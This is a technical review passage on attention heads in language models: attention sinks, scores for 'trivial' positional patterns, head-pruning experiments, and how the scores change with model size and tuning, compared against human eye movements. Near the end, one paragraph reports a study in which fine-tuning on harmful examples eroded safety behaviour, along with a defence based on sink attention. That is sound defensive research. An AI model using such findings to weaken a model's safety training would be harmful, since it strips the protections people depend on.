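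If the trivial-pattern regressions were separate for each sentence, having more heads would raise the scores of larger LLaMA models. This effect therefore can't explain why the reported score falls with model size, and the fall might have been steeper without it. Comparisons between LLaMA and GPT-2 large are harder to interpret because GPT-2 large has far fewer heads per layer. Regressing in the 2023 direction avoids this problem because the number of predictors, one or three, is the same for every model.

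### What deleting the start token changes

Gao and colleagues delete the start token, so the score leaves out LLaMA's main attention sink, even though attention to the first position is one of the three patterns it is supposed to capture.

GPT-2 has no start token by default, so if the sentence is given to it in the usual way, the first word is also the first token and therefore the sink. The same table of marks then includes the main sink in GPT-2 but not in LLaMA. Neither paper discusses this difference.

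Suppose both models contain a head that gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token it receives and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the words so far. In GPT-2, the large weights are in the column for the first word, and the head's R squared on the combined table is 0.24. In LLaMA, the large weights are in the deleted column. The remaining weights are evenly spread and a fifth of their usual size, and R squared is 0.12. With three separate tables, the scores are 0.99 for GPT-2 and 0.35 for LLaMA, although the two heads behave the same way.

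The start token can also affect LLaMA's score after it is deleted, because the attention it received determines how much weight is left for the words. In an ordinary regression, dividing all of a head's weights by five doesn't change the score, because a coefficient five times as large compensates. A ridge penalty penalizes that larger coefficient, so the score can fall. For example, the head that divides its attention among the marked cells scored 0.73 with a penalty of 1. If it first gives 0.8 of every word's attention to the start token, and the remaining weights are not rescaled, its score drops to 0.13.

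This extreme drop occurs only when the head is the sole predictor. With thirty-two identical copies of the head, the regression could give each a small coefficient, and the score would be 0.75. In a real layer, the size of the effect depends on how many heads follow the patterns and how much attention weight they leave for the words. If only a few heads follow the patterns, a model could get a lower score for trivial pattern reliance because those heads attend more to the start token, which is itself a trivial pattern.

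## Measuring what a head contributes and what is lost without it

To find out how much a head affects the model, researchers can measure the size of the vectors it adds to the residual stream, or remove or alter the head and see how much worse the model gets. Shares and regression scores do not measure this effect.

### Counting vector length as well as weight

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of the vector that the head takes from it. In the notation used so far, the contribution of token $j$ to position $i$ is

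$$\| a_{ij}\, v_j W_O \| = a_{ij}\, \| v_j W_O \|$$

Suppose a head is processing "live" and attends to two tokens, the start token and "humans". After multiplication by the output matrix, their value vectors are (0.1, 0) and (3, 4), respectively.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of vector | Contribution | Share of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 15% |
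| "humans" | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 | 85% |

By weight, this head attends almost entirely to the start token. By length, most of what it moves comes from "humans".

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, using the Wikipedia passages in which Clark and colleagues had found heavy attention to the separator. The separator, full stops and commas received large weights but generally contributed little. The more weight a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), while ordinary words showed almost no such relation (−0.06). This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing to add.

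A preference for rare words also doesn't show in the attention weights. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (correlation 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to the attention weight a word received (0.06).

Models with a causal mask show a similar gap between weight and contribution at the first token. In *RecurFormer*, Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured each token's contribution by multiplying its attention weight by the length of its value vector. In Llama 2 7B, the first token's average contribution was 0.0013, a quarter of the 0.0052 for other tokens. In Qwen2 7B, the figures were 0.012 and 0.018. The researchers call the difference in Llama 2 7B significant because the confidence intervals do not overlap, but the intervals printed in the paper do.

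Adding the lengths of a head's contributions ignores their directions. Two contributions of length 1 that point in opposite directions cancel out. In the example above, the contributions sum to (0.39, 0.4), which has a length of 0.56, slightly less than the 0.59 obtained by adding the two lengths. Measuring how much a head adds therefore requires measuring its total output.

Even a large output may matter little compared with the vector already in the residual stream. In the follow-up study *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues extended the analysis to the residual connection and the step that rescales the vectors. They concluded that mixing tokens through attention affects their vectors less than researchers had assumed, which could explain why discarding learned attention patterns often does little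 harm.

### Twelve scores for inactive heads

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared ways of finding inactive heads and then tested whether the models could do without them. They began with six scores.

| What the score uses | Score | A head may be inactive if the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Average weight on the first token | high |
| Attention weights | Average entropy of the rows (how widely each token spreads its attention) | low |
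| Value vectors | Length of the first token's value vector | low |
| Value vectors | Average length of all value vectors | low |
| Head output | Length of the output at the last token | low |
| Head output | Average length of the output over all tokens | low |

The other six are the same scores, each divided by its average over all heads in the layer. The division matters because typical lengths vary with depth. In Llama 3.2 3B, a value vector of length 1 can be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last. If the four heads of a layer have average output lengths of 0.2, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, the layer average is 1.0 and the first head has a relative score of 0.2.

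The scores flag quite different heads. When each score flagged about a tenth of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 19% of the heads flagged by any score based on value vectors or outputs were also among those with the most weight on the first token, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

The researchers tested 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each question in the MMLU exam, they computed a score for every head, set the outputs of heads with scores beyond a threshold to zero, and recorded the model's answer. The set of zeroed heads could change from one question to the next. They varied the threshold so that up to about 30% of heads were zeroed, and looked for the largest share they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

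| Model | Silenced by first-token weight | Silenced by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The average output length relative to the layer was the best score overall. It ranked first in eight models and in the top three in 13. First-token weight ranked first in only two, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 14B.

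The comparison somewhat favours the newer scores, because one score is compared with the best of eleven, and that best score is chosen for each model using the same exam as the test. In Qwen2.5 3B, for example, 8.8% of heads are silenced using the best score, but only 7.3% using the relative output length. This selection can't explain most of the gap, since the relative output length is the best score in eight of the 14 models, including all four versions of OLMo 2. The newer scores also do better on average in two other tests. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, the figures are 10.0% for first-token weight and 21.4% for the best other score. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, they are 6.9% and 14.5%.

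First-token weight is an especially poor way to identify idle heads in OLMo 2, whose heads often use a second sink later in the text. Qwen2.5 7B tends to use the second token as its sink. A head that puts its surplus weight on one of these other tokens can be just as idle as one that attends to the first token, even though its first-token share is low.

First-token weight also depends heavily on the input. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo 2 7B Instruct, the researchers had to set its threshold at 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande and 0.265 on PIQA. The heads flagged on MMLU therefore include some that give the first token less than a tenth of their attention. Most of them were in late layers, including one layer where over 60% of heads were flagged, while many of those flagged on PIQA were in early layers. By contrast, the threshold for relative output length stayed between 0.435 and 0.473,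 and the heads flagged by that measure were in much the same layers in all three tests.

These results concern heads that a model can do without when it answers a multiple-choice question in a single step. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test longer generated answers, where one wrong token can spoil the rest. They also measured head outputs before multiplying them by $W_O$, which can enlarge or shrink them. When they included $W_O$ in three models, the average share of removable heads barely changed, from 8.6% to 8.3%.

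### Removing sink heads

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* tests first-token weight more harshly, by removing the same heads for every input. The researchers ran each model on MMLU questions, ranked its heads by average weight on the start token, and removed the highest-ranking ones by setting their part of $W_O$ to zero. They left the first and last layers intact and did not retrain the models. The accuracies below are averages over eight multiple-choice tests, and perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text.

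| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | none | 64.8% | 10.2 |
| | 12.5% | 64.1% | 11.3 |
| | 25% | 62.4% | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 67.3% | 7.7 |
| | 12.5% | 66.9% | 11.2 |
| | 25% | 63.1% | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | none | 64.9% | 17.3 |
| | 12.5% | 64.3% | 19.9 |
| | 25% | 60.2% | 34.9 |

Removing an eighth of the heads lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in all three models. Scores fell more on tasks where the model had to write out an answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49% to 45%, Gemma 3 4B from 39% to 26% and Qwen3 4B from 86% to 32%. Gemma 3 4B's score for summarizing long government reports fell by almost half.

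One possible reason is that the researchers chose the heads using multiple-choice questions. A head that is idle on those questions may be needed for multi-step arithmetic, just as the Llama 2 head described earlier is idle on Wikipedia articles but active on code.

The increase in perplexity also shows that these heads contribute to ordinary prediction. Removing an eighth of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B using a criterion based on parameter sizes and input activations instead raised perplexity only to 8.5, although accuracy was lower, at 64.7%. Heads that give the start token a lot of weight are therefore good candidates for removal if the aim is to preserve exam scores, but less so if it is to preserve prediction.

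### Removing the start token instead

Removing a sink head has a very different effect from removing the token it attends to. In the two-token example, removing the head takes away an output of length 0.56. Removing the start token but keeping the head gives "humans" the full softmax weight of 1 and increases the length of the head's output to 5, about nine times what it was.

Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a fixed start token. Removing that token raised the models' perplexity from about 15 to 1,900. Perplexity changed far less when the start token was removed from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral.

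Removing the start token does harm because the heads have learned to use it, but a good model doesn't need one. Peng and colleagues trained models with and without a start token and found little difference in performance. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the models scored 49.7% with the token and 50.1% without it. After five times as much training, they scored 59.1% and 59.0%.

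### Early tests in translation models

Removing a head shows whether its output matters, but not whether its attention pattern needs to depend on the text. To test that, researchers can keep the head and fix its pattern in advance. If the model works as well as before, the dependence wasn't needed. Researchers ran both kinds of test on translation models in 2019 and 2020, mostly in the encoder, which reads the source sentence and has no causal mask.

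Voita and colleagues let training decide which heads to remove. They multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1, and continued training a finished model with a penalty on open gates:

$$\text{loss} = \text{translation loss} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

During this training, each gate takes random values, and the model learns the probability that the gate is open. Raising $\lambda$ increases the penalty on open gates, so more of them close. Nearly every gate ended up either fully open or fully closed. The researchers kept the decoder, the part that writes the translation, unchanged so that it could not compensate for the removed heads.

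"Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention" measured translation quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its score by only 0.15 points. A model for film subtitles stayed within 0.25 points of its original score with four heads.

The heads that attend to neighbouring tokens and those that follow grammatical relations were among the last to be pruned. Many positional heads also ranked among the most important in a separate estimate of how much each head contributes to the prediction. A fixed attention pattern therefore did not indicate that a head was unimportant. However, the remaining heads could adapt during pruning, so the pruning results show how few heads a model can work with rather than how many the original model was using.

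Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, went further and trained models in which most heads could not choose where to attend. The paper already describes such positional patterns as "trivial". In each encoder layer, seven of the eight heads had fixed patterns:

- the current token
- the previous token
- the next token
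- the tokens further to the left, with more weight on nearer ones
- the tokens further to the right, with more weight on nearer ones
- the whole sentence, with more weight towards the end
- the whole sentence, with more weight towards the start

The seven heads with fixed patterns still learned what to copy, and the eighth head also learned where to attend. With 2.9 million training sentences and six layers each in the encoder and decoder, the model with fixed patterns scored 24.6 on English-to-German translation, against 25.0 for a model with eight learned heads. The difference was not statistically significant. A model with one learned head and no fixed ones scored 23.9, so the fixed heads improved the score. With little training data, fixed patterns were better than learned ones, for example raising the Vietnamese-to-English score from 26.2 to 29.2.

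The researchers then switched off one pattern at a time in the trained models, in all encoder layers at once. Across eight combinations of language pair and decoder size, losing the previous-token heads cost between 2.3 and 5.7 points. Losing the current-token heads never changed the score by more than 0.2 points in either direction, and losing the heads that favour the start of the sentence cost at most 0.3. (This last pattern covers the whole sentence, so it is not the same as attention to the first token.)

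These patterns are equally easy to specify without reading the text, but they differ greatly in importance. A score that adds up attention to the first, previous and current tokens cannot show which pattern a model depends on.

Some tasks benefited from attention that depends on the text. Switching off the learned head in a German–English model with a six-layer decoder lowered BLEU by 0.8 points and accuracy on a test of words with several meanings from 83.4% to 81.6%. With a one-layer decoder, BLEU fell by 4.1 points, which suggests that a larger decoder, whose attention remained fully learned, can make up for the lack of learned attention in the encoder.

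### Replacing attention with a constant matrix

The translation models grew up with their fixed patterns. To test how far existing models depend on choosing where to attend, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, took finished models and replaced each head's attention matrices with their average over many texts. If $A^h(x)$ is the matrix of head $h$ for text $x$, then the constant matrix is

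$$C^h = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} A^h(x)$$

where $N$ is the number of texts. The head still copies information from one token to another, but the proportions depend only on position. This covers far more than the three trivial patterns, because $C^h$ can be any arrangement of weights. About 90% of the constant matrices had a strong diagonal, from attention to the token itself or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on special tokens.

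The researchers tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa in two sizes each. These models read text in both directions and were trained to fill in missing words or do similar tasks. The researchers froze the models, trained a small classifier on their internal vectors, and compared its performance on six tasks with normal and constant attention. Replacing every attention matrix with a constant one lowered performance by an average of 8% relative to the original score. When they replaced only the half of the heads that depended least on the text, performance usually didn't drop much, and a few models improved.

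The average hides large differences between tasks. These are the results for the smaller RoBERTa model on five of them, where higher is better:

| Attention matrices | Grammatical or not | Sentiment | Does one sentence follow from another? | Finding names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Constant average | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
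| Each token attends only to itself | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| All heads removed | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

Labelling parts of speech required no text-dependent attention, but the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell by a third without it. When finding names, the model kept nearly all of its performance with constant attention but lost over a third of it when the heads were removed. The heads were therefore important for this task even though their patterns hardly needed to depend on the text. Making every token attend only to itself was no better than removing the heads. This is consistent with same-token attention adding little, but it is not a fair test of heads that naturally attend to their own token, because it also forced heads that had learned other patterns into an unfamiliar one.

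The models got worse by a larger margin at the task they were trained on, predicting missing words. The logarithm of perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 in the three smaller models, which means perplexity became roughly three to four times as high if the logarithm is natural, as is usual. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models are so specialised in this task that they cope badly with any change. In support, they found an increase of only 0.44 in ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task, though it was much worse at predicting missing words to begin with. The result is still a reason not to rely on classification tasks alone when estimating how much worse a next-token predictor would become.

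Hassid and colleagues also found that the better a model was with normal attention, the larger the share of its performance it lost with constant attention. They take this as a hint that better models make more use of text-dependent attention, which bears on the claim that better models rely less on trivial patterns.

The two RoBERTa models illustrate the trend. Averaged over the six tasks, the smaller one scores 0.81 and the larger one 0.83 with normal attention. With constant attention, both score 0.75. The larger model loses its advantage, as we would expect if that advantage came from choosing better where to attend. But the larger model also has 24 layers instead of 12. If replacing attention in each layer distorts the vectors a little, the distortions would build up over more layers, and the larger model would lose more even if it used attention in the same way. The comparison across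 model families has a similar problem, since BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa differ in more than how well they perform. For instance, DeBERTa uses positional information to calculate its attention weights.

Even if the trend is real, it concerns a different quantity from reliance on trivial patterns. Hassid and colleagues measure how much performance a model loses when its attention patterns can no longer change with the text. The regression score measures how closely the model's attention weights match three particular patterns, and it can fall without any change in what the model depends on. For example, if a head switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the one before it, its regression score would fall, although its pattern would be just as fixed.

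### Replacing heads that attend to recent tokens

In *RecurFormer*, Yan and colleagues replaced local attention in decoder language models with a cheaper mechanism. They measured the share of a head's attention that stays within $k$ tokens of the current one:

$$\frac{\sum_{|i-j| \le k} a_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}}$$

They left out the first token, because the attention sink there made it hard to recognise heads that otherwise attend to nearby text. Over 1,024 Wikipedia articles, they counted how often each head's share exceeded a threshold and ranked the heads by that count.

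They then replaced the highest-ranking heads with Mamba units, which do not have to store every earlier token. After they replaced half of the heads and continued training on Wikipedia, perplexity rose from 9.0 to 9.2 in Llama 2 7B, from 9.2 to 9.7 in Qwen2 7B and from 12.1 to 14.2 in the much smaller Qwen2 0.5B.

The researchers also trained the models to follow a chain of random strings scattered through a long text, and scored them by the share of the chain they reproduced before their first mistake. With 90% of its heads replaced, Llama 2 7B scored 0.84 instead of 0.89, and Qwen2 7B scored 0.91 instead of 1.00. The memory needed for earlier tokens fell by nearly 90%. Qwen2 0.5B scored 0.82 with half its heads replaced, but only 0.05 with three quarters replaced. With no attention heads left, all three models scored 0.

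The replaced heads mostly did not need direct access to every earlier token. They may still have been important, since the new units replaced their function and the models had time to adapt. A fixed pattern might not have been enough to replace them, because what a Mamba unit keeps depends on the text. The few remaining attention heads were enough for the models to find distant strings, which the models could not do at all without them.

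## What the scores show about model size and instruction tuning

Gao and colleagues used their regression score to compare models of different sizes, and to compare base models with instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further on examples of instructions and good responses. Their 2023 and 2025 studies use the same LLaMA models and English articles, but the results only partly agree.

### The 2023 results

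In the first study, Gao and colleagues divided each model's layers into quarters and compared the 7B and 13B versions (7 and 13 billion parameters) of LLaMA and two tuned models based on it, Alpaca and Vicuna. Alpaca was further trained on 52,000 instructions with responses generated by GPT-3, and Vicuna on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

In all three cases, the 13B model relied less on the trivial patterns in its deeper layers and slightly more in the second quarter. Reliance declined similarly from LLaMA 13B to 30B. Tuning had an opposite but smaller effect, raising reliance in the deeper layers and lowering it slightly in the second quarter. Gao and colleagues concluded that larger models have "a more contextualized and adaptive language perception", and that making a model larger could compensate for the effect of tuning.

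The paper reports these changes as relative differences, which are hard to interpret without the underlying scores. A drop of 0.05 is a 50% fall from a score of 0.10 but only about an 8% fall from 0.60. The introduction calls the effect of model size significant, but the section on these results describes no statistical test.

### The 2025 scores

The supplement to the second study gives each model's score, averaged over its layers. The standard deviation shows how much the layers differ.

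| Model | Tuned? | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large (774M) | no | 0.436 | 0.236 |
| LLaMA 7B | no | 0.497 | 0.133 |
| Alpaca 7B | yes | 0.496 | 0.137 |
| Vicuna 7B | yes | 0.491 | 0.135 |
| Gemma-Instruct 7B | yes | 0.483 | 0.166 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | yes | 0.491 | 0.178 |
| LLaMA 13B | no | 0.499 | 0.123 |
| Alpaca 13B | yes | 0.482 | 0.124 |
| Vicuna 13B | yes | 0.477 | 0.131 |
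| LLaMA 30B | no | 0.455 | 0.143 |
| LLaMA 65B | no | 0.454 | 0.149 |

The whole decrease in the base LLaMA models' score happens between 13B and 30B, although the published article describes the score as decreasing from 7B to 65B. The score does not fall from 7B to 13B, the main comparison in the 2023 paper, and it hardly changes from 30B to 65B. The scores for Alpaca and Vicuna each fall by 0.014 from 7B to 13B, but neither difference is significant.

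The smallest model, GPT-2 large, has the lowest score. This is only weak evidence that small models rely less on trivial patterns, because GPT-2 large also has fewer heads per layer than the LLaMA models and no start token by default, and both differences can affect the score. Excluding GPT-2 large for these reasons leaves only four base models, with a single drop in score among them.

### How strong is the evidence for a fall?

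Gao and colleagues compared the models in pairs and listed every difference with a p-value below 0.1. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true scores were equal. Two differences are significant at the usual 0.05 level: LLaMA 7B against 30B (p = 0.045) and LLaMA 13B against 30B (p = 0.032). The differences between 7B and 65B (p = 0.097) and between 13B and 65B (p = 0.080) are not significant at that level.

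Eleven models make 55 pairs, so about three pairs would pass the 0.05 level by chance even if all the models had the same true score. The article's methods section mentions a correction for multiple tests, but the listed p-values look uncorrected. For example, the reported t-value for 7B against 30B is 2.036, which gives p = 0.045 in a single test on 32 and 60 layers. No difference passes after the usual false-discovery-rate correction, whether it covers all 55 pairs or only the six pairs of base LLaMA models.

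The reported t-values are also higher than expected from the published averages. A standard test using the means, standard deviations and numbers of layers gives a t-value of about 1.4 (p ≈ 0.17) for 7B against 30B and about 1.6 (p ≈ 0.11) for 13B against 30B. Gao and colleagues standardised the scores before testing them, which may explain the difference.

Even a clear difference in scores would not show that model size caused it. The test treats each model's layers as its sample, but there is only one model of each size, and the models differ in more than size. Meta trained LLaMA 7B and 13B on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger models on 1.4 trillion, so the only drop in the scores coincides with an increase in training text.

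The tuned models score slightly lower than the LLaMA models of the same size, by 0.001 and 0.006 at 7B and by 0.017 and 0.022 at 13B. None of these differences is significant, and their direction is the opposite of what the 2023 paper reported. Gemma-Instruct and Mistral-Instruct provide little evidence about tuning, because the study compares them with LLaMA 7B rather than with their own base models.

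### Why the two studies can disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from reversing the regression, because extra heads that attend by content can lower the 2023 score without lowering the 2025 score. LLaMA 7B has 32 heads per layer and LLaMA 13B has 40. Suppose the eight extra heads all attend by content and have an R squared of zero. If the 2023 score is an average over heads, it falls by a fifth, while the 2025 score need not fall.

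The first version of the 2025 study, *Increasing large language models' alignment with language processing in the human brain*, had a mislabelled figure that could have led readers to conclude that larger models are more sensitive to trivial patterns. In the published reviews, one referee read it that way and asked whether the patterns were an artefact of scaling. Gao and colleagues apologised, corrected the figure and replied that sensitivity decreases with size. They cited the charts in their 2023 paper as showing the correct results, but those charts are not an independent check on the 2025 scores because they come from the earlier version of the regression.

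### First-token attention in larger models

Counts of attention sinks in newer models suggest the opposite. Barbero and colleagues ran three Llama 3.1 models on 170 prompts and counted the heads that gave the start token an average weight above 0.8. The last column below is derived from their figures.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads above 0.8 | Number of other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% | about 550 |
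| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% | about 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% | about 3,500 |

The share of heads with a strong sink rises with model size, as the researchers expected from their theory that sinks limit mixing between tokens. Most of the increase comes between 8B and 70B. Comparing sizes within this family is better than comparing different families, because Meta probably trained the three models in similar ways, but there is only one model of each size.

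Results for other families are less consistent. In their main text, Gu and colleagues state that larger models have more obvious sinks only in the Pythia family, where even the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, has some. In an appendix, however, they report that sinks become stronger with size within each family they examined. But their figures for LLaMA 2 show no increase, with sinks in 92.5% of heads in the 7B model and 91.7% in the 13B model.

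The choice of threshold may explain some of this. In many 7B models, nearly all heads already pass Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3, so the count of passing heads can't rise much with model size.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B had similar distributions of head scores on most measures, but the 14B model differed from them on nearly all. They compared the distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the scores in one distribution have to shift to produce the other. If two heads score 0.1 and 0.5 in one model and 0.2 and 0.6 in another, the distance is 0.1. The 14B model's distribution of first-token weights was closer to those of the Llama models. The distance has no direction, so it does not show whether the 14B model attends more to the first token. The sink may also have moved, since in Qwen2.5 7B it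 tends to be on the second token.

### The effect of context length

Training on longer texts produced many more sinks in the small models of Barbero and colleagues but only slightly more in the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues. Barbero and colleagues also varied which earlier text a token could attend to. Developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into chunks of equal length. With an ordinary causal mask, a token can attend to earlier documents in its chunk. A stricter mask limits it to its own document, which often leaves much less text to attend to.

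In models with 120 million parameters trained without a start token, the stricter mask reduced the share of heads with a first-token sink from 65% to 28%. Adding a start token to each document raised the share to 83%. Prediction loss was between 2.67 and 2.69 in all three cases. Choices about training data and masks can therefore change first-token attention greatly at the same model size, with almost no effect on prediction. Comparisons between model families mix the effects of these choices with the effect of size.

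A model that attends less to the first token also does not necessarily make better use of a long text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compared two models on texts of 768 tokens and found that the one with less first-token attention depended more on the end of the text. The paper adds that developers of the models with the longest context windows do not publish first-token figures, so it is unclear whether the Llama 3.1 trend continues in those models.

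### How the score can fall while first-token attention rises

Gao and colleagues delete the start token before running their regression, while Barbero and colleagues measure the attention this token receives. A larger model can therefore give the start token more attention and still score lower on trivial pattern reliance.

More attention to the start token could cause the lower score. Suppose a head reading a ten-word sentence divides its attention between the start token and the previous word, except that the first word attends to itself instead of a previous word. The head gives the start token 50% of its weight in a small model and 80% in a large one, so the weights left after the deletion are 0.5 and 0.2. With a single head and a ridge penalty of 1, R squared is 0.21 for the small model and 0.10 for the large one, even though the large model's head gives more weight to a trivial pattern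 and its attention among the words follows the same pattern as the small model's.

The drop would be much smaller in a layer with many similar heads, so the example shows that a growing sink could lower the score, but not that this happened in LLaMA.

Larger models also have more heads of every kind. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads without a strong sink falls from 54% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but their number rises from about 550 to about 3,500. A larger model can therefore have a larger share of heads that attend strongly to the start token and still have many more heads that are free to attend by content.

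Neither paper measured both quantities in the same models. The regression scores come from the original LLaMA models reading single sentences, while the Llama 3.1 figures come from a later model family and different prompts. Running the regression on Llama 3.1 with and without the start token would show how much deleting that token changes the scores. The evidence so far does not support a general claim that larger models attend less to trivial positions, and in Llama 3.1 the larger models attend to them more if the start token counts as the first token.

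### What fine-tuning changes

Most measurements suggest that ordinary fine-tuning has little effect on first-token attention. Gu and colleagues compared four base models with their chat versions, again counting heads with an average first-token weight above 0.3:

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 88.3% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 99.0% | 98.9% |

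They call the effect insignificant. That fits the three LLaMA models, but the share in Mistral fell by nine percentage points.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues followed OLMo 2 7B through three stages of fine-tuning: training on example responses, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning. They also compared three other base models with their tuned versions. On all 12 scores for inactive heads, the tuned models were closest to their own base models, and the score distributions hardly changed. Comparing distributions would miss some changes in individual heads. For example, if one head's first-token weight rose from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the distribution would stay the same.

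The same study's removal tests suggest that tuning can change which heads a model needs. In OLMo 2 7B, the share of heads that the researchers could silence with little loss of exam accuracy rose from 8.3% to 19.0% after the first stage of tuning, and stayed near 20% after the next two. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was lower in the tuned model than in the base model. Two models with similar distributions of attention scores may therefore depend on their heads to different extents.

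The effect of tuning may also depend on the text. Gao and colleagues compared whole attention matrices by calculating, for each sentence,

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left[\sum_j a_{ij}\log\frac{a_{ij}}{b_{ij}} + \sum_j b_{ij}\log\frac{b_{ij}}{a_{ij}}\right]$$

where $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ are the weights in the two matrices. The result is zero if the matrices are identical. As a yardstick, they used the difference between two versions of Vicuna 13B with the same training data and only minor differences in training. Going from 7B to 13B changed attention by more than this yardstick in LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. Tuning did so only in Vicuna 13B.

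They then put an instruction before each sentence, such as "Please translate this sentence into German:", and measured how attention within the sentence changed. In the deeper layers, attention changed more in the tuned models than in LLaMA. A prefix of five random words did not have this effect. The 2023 paper found that LLaMA was also sensitive to the instructions, especially in its early layers, but the 2025 article by Gao and colleagues reports no such sensitivity. The trivial-pattern scores come from sentences without instructions, so they may not reflect changes that appear only when a model is given an instruction.

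In a 2026 experiment, Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on data that included harmful examples changed attention to the sink by different amounts on different texts. For each head, they subtracted the average attention to the sink on harmful prompts with refusals from the average on harmful prompts with harmful answers. In one setup, the number of heads with a positive difference rose from 553 to 580 as the share of harmful training examples increased from zero to a half.

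That is a small shift, and the count ignores how much each head changes. A head whose difference moves from −0.001 to 0.001 counts as much as one whose difference changes drastically. The researchers also tested whether they could use the difference to protect a model. During fine-tuning, they penalised each head with a positive difference in proportion to that difference. Compared with six other defences, this lowered the share of harmful responses by an average of 5.5 to 11.4 percentage points, with similar accuracy on the fine-tuning task. The penalty uses the difference between two kinds of text, which an average over all texts would hide.

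## Comparison with human readers and the claim that less reliance is better

Comparing two models' trivial pattern reliance is of little use for judging their quality unless a lower score is better. Gao and colleagues argued in 2023 that lower is better, based mainly on evidence from human readers. They ran the same regression on eye movements, found that non-native readers of English score higher than native readers, and took a high score as a sign of weaker language understanding.

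### Eye movements as a matrix

The eye movements come from the Reading Brain dataset, which has data from 52 native English speakers and 56 non-native learners. The participants read five English articles on science and technology in a brain scanner, one sentence at a time and at their own pace, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

A reader's eyes move along a line in jumps. For each reader and sentence, Gao and colleagues counted these jumps in a table with a row for each word the eyes left and a column for each word they landed on. They used the number of jumps rather than their duration to reduce the influence of word length. They kept only the lower triangle of the table, which holds the jumps back to earlier words, because a language model's attention also only goes back. Nastase (2025) reports in *Larger language models better align with the reading brain* that these backward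 jumps make up 15–25% of the total and that their role in comprehension is still not fully understood.

Gao and colleagues (2025) give the order in which one participant looked at the words of "Could humans live on Mars some day": humans, humans, Could, humans, on, Mars, on, some, some, day. Only two of these jumps go back, from "humans" to "Could" and from "Mars" to "on". This reader's table therefore has a 1 in two of the cells below the diagonal and a 0 in the other 19.

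### The scores and the argument

Gao and colleagues scored the readers by using the three trivial patterns to predict each person's jump counts, just as they had predicted the models' attention weights.

| Readers | Lowest R squared | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native (52) | 0.005 | 0.047 | 0.153 |
| Non-native (56) | 0.013 | 0.089 | 0.217 |

The difference between the means is highly significant, although the groups overlap. If the scores in each group are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen non-native reader has about a 79% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen native reader.

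The researchers also measured how closely the models resemble the readers. They used the attention weights of all the heads in a layer to predict each reader's jumps, averaged R squared over the readers, and kept the layer with the highest average. They divided that average by a ceiling, which is the average R squared when the group's mean jump counts are used to predict each member's own. Every model resembled the non-native readers more than the native ones. LLaMA 7B reached 53% of the ceiling for native readers and 62% for non-native readers, and LLaMA 65B reached 64% and 70%.

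The case for lower reliance combines these results with the model scores:

- The trivial patterns contain no linguistic or factual information.
- Non-native readers, who presumably understand English less well, follow the patterns more than native readers do.
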